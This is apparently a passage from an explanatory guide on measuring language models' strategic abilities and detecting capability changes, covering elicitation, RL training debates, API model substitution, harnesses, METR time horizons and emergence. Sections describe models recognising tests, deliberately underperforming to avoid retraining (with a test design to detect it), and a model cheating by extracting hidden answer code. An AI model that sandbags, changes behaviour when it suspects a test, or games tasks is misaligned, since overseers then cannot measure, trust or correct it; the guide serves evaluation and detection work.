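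An outside program that picks out the model's successful attempt supplies part of the ability. The model could instead choose its own most common answer, but when only 10% of its answers are right, this works only if each wrong answer appears less than 10% of the time.

Guessing is a serious problem in games with few actions. A player who chooses between two actions by tossing a coin will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that outputs random tokens and so could produce any answer by luck. A tester can reduce the problem by counting an attempt as successful only if the model gets 20 different games right in a row. A coin-tosser would succeed about once in a million attempts, while a model that gets each game right 90% of the time would succeed in about 12% of attempts.

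### Tools and further training

A tool can perform a step that the model can't. In Foster's experiment, a random-number tool let the models match stated probabilities, which they couldn't do without it. The tool supplied the randomness and the prompt supplied the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the models could find a mixed equilibrium. A program that solves payoff matrices would supply even more, leaving the model only to enter the payoffs and copy out the solution. If the model writes that program itself, it supplies the method and the computer only does the arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model is complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model.

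Further training is the strongest way to elicit an ability, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it changes the weights. It may make a method the model already had reliable, or teach it a new one. Nie and colleagues' model solved many more large games after training on small ones, but four attempts per game are too few to tell whether it could have found those solutions before training.

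Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began a dispute about whether this training gives models new abilities. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it, given 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, and doesn't give them new ways of reasoning.

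They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the original model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in one set, at least one solution was valid throughout. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, known as distillation, did extend what a model could solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. The fall may reflect a single problem, since these percentages would match 20 and then 19 problems solved out of 30.

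How this training works helps explain the pattern. A common method scores each attempt at a problem relative to a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r scores (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes the right one more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

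Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this obstacle in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They added a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what each model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning. Three rounds raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the new solutions came partly from the teacher.

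Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also found that no new methods emerged. They taught small models to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards, working backwards, or randomly mixing the two, then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. Models that knew one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). Models that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. Similarly, a model that knew several heuristics for a game could improve a lot by learning when to use each, without ever predicting what its opponent will do.

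Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine existing skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that this happened when a model already had the component skills. Without those skills, the model before reinforcement learning did about as well as the trained one once it had 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved puzzles whose solutions had structures they had not met in training, and Park and colleagues argue that pass@k alone doesn't reveal this. Training the skills separately may not be enough, however, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that models also needed practice on tasks that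 combined them.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If complete solutions already appear among its attempts, training makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but never produces a complete solution, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training first. Qu tested this on three small models and found that having all the skills was not enough. Some models failed to improve because no complete solution appeared during training, but they improved substantially after seeing a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills.

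Most of these controlled experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so we can't infer how much reinforcement learning has added to frontier models. The two sides also use different standards for ability. Yue and colleagues say a model can solve a problem if one of many attempts succeeds, whereas Harding and Sharadin require reliable success. If training raises a model's success rate from 1% to 90%, and no prompt could have done the same, the model has gained an ability by Harding and Sharadin's standard but not by Yue and colleagues'.

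Before training a model on games, a tester should sample it many times on the test games. It also helps to check separately whether the model can read the payoffs, predict the opponent's move and best-respond to a stated move. If it can do all three before training but never combines them, and afterwards combines them reliably on new games, the training has probably taught it to do so.

### Models that recognise a test

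A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read transcripts of both kinds and answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

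The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and newer models from the same company did better. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their figures can't show how fast this ability is improving.

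Elicitation affected these results too. Using the same questions for every model, rather than choosing them for each one, lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. In one experiment, the models gave real conversations an average score of about 0.5, so they often mistook real use for a test. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can tell tests from real use.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether they consider it unprompted or act on it. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Such mentions may understate recognition, because written reasoning can be incomplete. In some open models, researchers have changed safety-related behaviour by steering activations associated with recognising tests.

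Most models would probably classify a bare payoff matrix, with actions labelled by neutral letters, as a test. A tester can put the same payoffs into a realistic email exchange between a buyer and a seller, then use questions like Li and colleagues' to check whether the model still classifies it as a test. The game should have a dominant action, so that the new setting can't change the best response. If the model's choices change anyway, it may have recognised the matrix as a test, but the business wording could also have caused the change.

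### Underperforming on purpose

Language models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes failures, but not successes, even harder to interpret, because better prompts and more attempts may not help if the model is withholding its best answer.

Deliberate underperformance could itself be evidence of strategic reasoning, because the model would have to predict how the tester will respond to its score and choose the score that leads to the outcome it prefers. But a low score has other possible causes, and the tester can distinguish some of them by varying what the prompt says about the consequences of the score.

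| Explanation | No consequence stated | High scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lacks the ability** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Performs badly whenever the prompt mentions retraining** | High | Low | Low |
| **Imitates stories about machines that avoid retraining** | High | Low | High |
| **Best-responds to the tester, preferring to avoid retraining** | High | Low | High |

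The table doesn't separate imitation from a best response, so the tester needs a less familiar rule. Suppose the prompt says that the tester will retrain whichever of two models scores higher, and that the other model scored 70%. To avoid retraining but otherwise do well, a model should aim just below 70%, or just below 30% if the other model scored 30%. A model that just follows a rule to fail would score near zero in both cases. The tester can also check whether the model can predict the other model's score, by describing that model's ability instead of giving the score. A model with no preference about retraining would score high throughout, so its results wouldn't show whether it could underperform strategically.

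Scores below chance can also be a sign of hidden ability. A player who guesses between two actions in each of 50 games gets 15 or fewer right in only about one in 300 such tests, so a model that scores this low may know the right answers and be avoiding them. It may also be following a heuristic that gives wrong answers, which is especially likely if the tester deliberately chose games in which common heuristics fail.

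## Detecting that a model's capabilities have changed

A model's score on a set of games may rise from 60% in spring to 69% in autumn because its capability has improved. The score may also rise because the model has a new default answer, the software around it now brings out its ability better, or the test has become easier. The table gives a check for each cause.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
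|---|---|---|
| **The model** | The company retrains it and keeps the name | Compare its replies to fixed prompts with replies saved earlier |
| **Its habits** | It now defects whenever it is unsure | Use equal numbers of games in which each action is right |
| **The elicitation** | The software now keeps the model's earlier reasoning | Run the old and new settings on the same model |
| **The test** | The tester scores cheating differently | Rescore the saved answers, and rerun an open model whose weights the tester has saved |

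Several of these can change at once. Retraining a model usually changes its habits too, and the company often releases new software with it. The tester should therefore vary one thing at a time and see which change affects the score.

### Checking that the difference is larger than chance

Suppose a tester gives the same 200 newly generated games to the old and new versions of a model. The old version gets 120 right and the new version gets 138 right.

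| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total** | 138 | 62 | 200 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 42 games on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each would do better in about 21 of them. The actual split was 30 to 12, which gives a test statistic of (30 − 12)²/(30 + 12), or about 7.7. Two equally good versions would produce a value this large only about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006). An exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.008.

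Comparing only the totals, as if the two versions had played different games, gives weaker evidence of a change. The difference of 0.09 then has a standard error of about 0.048, which gives z ≈ 1.9 and p ≈ 0.06. The standard error is larger because this calculation treats differences in difficulty between games as chance variation. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points when results are paired by game, and from just below 0 to 18 when they are not.

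Pairing also reduces the number of games needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain like this one, from about 440 separate games for each version to about 200 shared games.

The model's answers are partly random, so some would change even if the same version played twice. These figures therefore don't mean that the model learned 30 games and forgot 12. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance.

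### A changed model behind an unchanged name

Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns replies. They can't see whether the provider has replaced the model, trained it further or quantized it (stored its weights less precisely to save money). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes.

The tester compares replies from the API with a reference set. For an open model, the reference replies can come from the published weights. For a closed model, they can come from the same API, but the tester has to save them before any change.

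Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the sets of old and new replies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and average this count separately over pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies and mixed pairs. The MMD is the average for old pairs plus the average for new pairs, minus twice the average for mixed pairs.

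For example, a model might answer a game with the letter A in 90% of runs before an update and 70% after it. Two old replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two new ones with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An old and a new reply match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the model still answered A in 90% of runs.

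The distance estimated from a limited number of replies is rarely exactly 0, even if nothing has changed. To see how large a distance chance alone produces, the tester can pool the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, the result is significant at the 5% level.

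Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantized, or watermarked so that software could later recognise their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It also had a better than even chance of detecting further training after only 42 steps, even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages.

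They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. In 11 cases, the replies differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test can miss a change in the order of moves because it compares tokens one position at a time. Suppose a model answers two rounds with AA or BB equally often, and its successor answers with AB or BA equally often. Both letters are still equally common in each position, so the MMD is 0, even though the successor alternates its moves instead of repeating them.

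Other researchers had less success with this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate at the 5% level. The measured distance between copies of the same model was also sometimes large, even for Together AI, whose services had all passed Gao and colleagues' audit. The study concludes that differences in the software that runs a model can produce false results.

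A provider may also send only some requests to a different model. If it sends one in ten, every difference in token frequencies is a tenth as large as it would be if it sent them all. The MMD adds up the squares of these differences, so it falls to a hundredth, from 0.08 to 0.0008 in the example above.

Later methods for such cases use the genuine model to score the replies. For each of 100 prompts, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks one reply from the API against 100 from the reference model. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needed a few hundred requests to detect that a provider had substituted another model in 10% of cases. It also met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested, so it seems to cope better with ordinary differences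 in software. Outsiders can't score replies this way for closed models, because they don't have the weights.

A change in a model's text doesn't always mean its capability has changed. Gao and colleagues found that, on coding problems, the distance between two services' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. To check for a change in strategy, a tester can run the test once on the full replies and once on the moves alone. If only the first test finds a difference, the model may be explaining itself differently while playing the same way.

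### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In the first reported figures, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeats, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

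Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers tested were prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the apparent decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. GPT-3.5's default guess had changed from "composite" to "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor called all four models "equally awful" at the task.

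One of the March replies that Chen and colleagues reproduce fits this explanation. GPT-4 divides 19,997 by one prime after another, finds no divisor and correctly concludes that it is prime. But at least four of the quotients are wrong, including 19,997 ÷ 23, which is given as about 869.87 instead of about 869.43. A model that was already going to answer "prime" could have produced this working, even though it looks like a test for primes.

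Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but the test could not have detected such a loss because every version was guessing. They pointed out that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which companies don't repeat for each update. This argument is weaker today because reinforcement learning after pretraining may also add abilities.

The same mistake is easy to make with games. Suppose a model defects in 90% of games where defecting is right and in 80% of games where cooperating is right. After an update, these rates fall to 20% and 10%. On a test of only Prisoner's Dilemmas, its score falls from 90% to 20%. On a test of only harmony games, where cooperating is right, its score rises from 20% to 90%. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 55% before and after the update. Its sensitivity, the difference between the two defection rates, also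 stays at 10 percentage points, so it is no better or worse at telling the games apart.

With a balanced set of games, the tester can tell a new default response from a change in how well the model distinguishes the games under one prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that a new version may need a slightly different prompt to show the same ability, so the tester should try several prompts before reporting a loss.

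### One model with two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of a task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its reasoning benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

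With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
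| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points. Effort mattered much more in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than in the Provider Adapter, where they varied by about 3 points. Varying effort in only one harness would therefore have misled a tester about how much Astra's performance depends on effort.

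Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Under the same conditions, the new model was still much better, with a gain of 55 points. The other 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of harness and effort.

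The harness had also made a large difference for Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older messages instead. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and recommends its own interface, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

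The same thing could happen in a repeated game. If the harness shows a model the past moves but deletes its past reasoning, the model has to work out its opponent's rule again in every round. A new harness that keeps the reasoning could then make the model look like a better learner, even though its weights have not changed.

The best check is to run both versions of the model with both harnesses. If the company has withdrawn the old version, the tester can still run the new one with the old harness and compare that score with the earlier result. Each harness suits a different purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It plans to report results from both.

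### Changes in the scoring and the analysis

Even when the model and harness stay the same, the choice of scoring rule can change a result completely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

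| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count them as failures** | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| **Leave them out** | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| **Count them as successes** | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The two larger estimates also exceed the longest tasks in the suite, none of which takes more than 30 hours.

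Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated can understate its capability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had no other way. But if the attempt counts as a success, the model gets credit for finding bugs in the test.

The rule for scoring cheating can reverse the direction of a measured change. Suppose an old version never cheats and solves 60% of tasks. The new version solves 70% of the tasks it attempts honestly, but it cheats in 20% of attempts. Its score is 0.8 × 70% = 56% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 76% if they count as successes. The new version looks worse than the old one only under the first rule. Testers should apply the same rule to both versions and report the rate of cheating separately.

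Estimates of a model's capabilities can also change because the statistical method changes. METR assumes that a model with time horizon h solves a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) explained that the program used to estimate h and β from a model's results had wrongly penalised large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models' answers had not changed.

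METR also showed that better answers could lower the estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and its estimate was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it also fell slowly at the long end. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A tester can check any scoring program for this problem by changing some wrong answers to right ones and seeing whether the score falls.

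Changing the tasks in a test can change a model's score as much as changing the statistical method. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. Comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would therefore count part of the change in the test as progress between models.

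*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the added tasks, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. To compare results from before and after such an update, the tester needs at least one model's results on both the old and new sets of tasks.

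Equal gains in a score can also reflect unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would appear to improve faster while its time horizon was between 3 and 30 minutes.

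### Why steady gains can look sudden

All-or-nothing scoring is a common reason steady improvement looks like a jump. Suppose a game requires ten correct steps in a row, such as ten best responses, each building on the one before. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it solves the game with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Games solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
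| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Accuracy per step rises by ten percentage points from each row to the next. The first two increases raise the share of games solved by less than 3 points in total, and the last raises it by 65. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the model had suddenly gained the ability to solve these games.

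A pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. In Nie and colleagues' matrix games, an answer succeeds if its normalised exploitability is below 0.10. If three successive versions of a model had exploitabilities of 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 on every game, their success rates would be 0%, 0% and 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a threshold.

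In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument against reports of emergent abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted the results with continuous measures. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

Part of their case depends on how strictly they define a jump. They counted a set of results as emergent if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges this definition with the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap is 85 points and the median difference is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step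 a jump.

Later work found that some jumps remain with continuous measures. Du and colleagues tested models at several points during pretraining in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two sets of multiple-choice questions, both accuracy and the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

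Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that had learned to add numbers, each starting from a different random point. Even on a continuous measure, their results fell into two clusters. The difference between two versions of a model could therefore depend partly on which cluster each fell into by chance.

In other cases, the model may have become better at using the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute apparently emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. To check whether the new version makes better use of such examples, a tester can run the old and new versions with and without them.

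All-or-nothing scores are still useful, because a negotiator who gets nine steps out of ten right may lose the deal. But they give little warning that a model is improving. In the table above, a model's accuracy per step can rise from 50% to 70% while its success rate stays below 3%. A tester who also records accuracy per step, or average exploitability, will see the improvement much earlier. If both kinds of score jump at the same time, the change is more likely to be real.

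### A monitoring routine

Someone who wants to follow a model over time can combine these checks as follows.

1. **Fix the settings.** Record the version of the model, the prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the token limit, the harness and the scoring code. Keep all of them the same in the main comparison, and save the raw answers so that any new scoring rule can also be applied to the old ones.

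2. **Keep a frozen set.** Give the model the same 200 games each time, with equal numbers for each right action, and don't publish them. This allows paired comparisons even after the company has withdrawn the old version. The provider still receives the prompts, so the games may eventually enter its training data.

3. **Draw fresh games.** Generate another 200 games from the same program each time, and give them to the old version too while it is still available. If the score rises on the frozen games but not on the fresh ones, the new version may have seen the frozen games in training.

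4. **Rerun a model that hasn't changed.** Save the weights of an open model and give it the frozen games each time. If its score moves by more than chance allows, something in the harness or the scoring has changed.

5. **Save replies for comparison.** Collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts under the same settings, and use them to test whether the model behind the name has changed.

6. **Repeat the elicitation.** Spend as much effort on finding good prompts and a suitable harness for the new version as for the old one, and report the result alongside the score with fixed settings. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes choosing the harness on a small set of development tasks before running a separate test set. This keeps the tester from picking whichever settings happened to do best on the test.

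7. **Set the threshold in advance.** Decide beforehand how large a change matters and how strong the evidence must be. With 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The gain from 120 to 138 right answers has a p-value of 0.006, so it would narrowly miss this threshold.

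Alternatively, after a significant result, the tester can run a second test on 200 new games and report a change only if that test is also significant in the same direction. This lowers the chance of a false alarm to 0.05 × 0.025, or one in 800 per month, which is about 1.5% per year. But the tester will miss more real changes. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of nine percentage points, both will detect it only 64% of the time.
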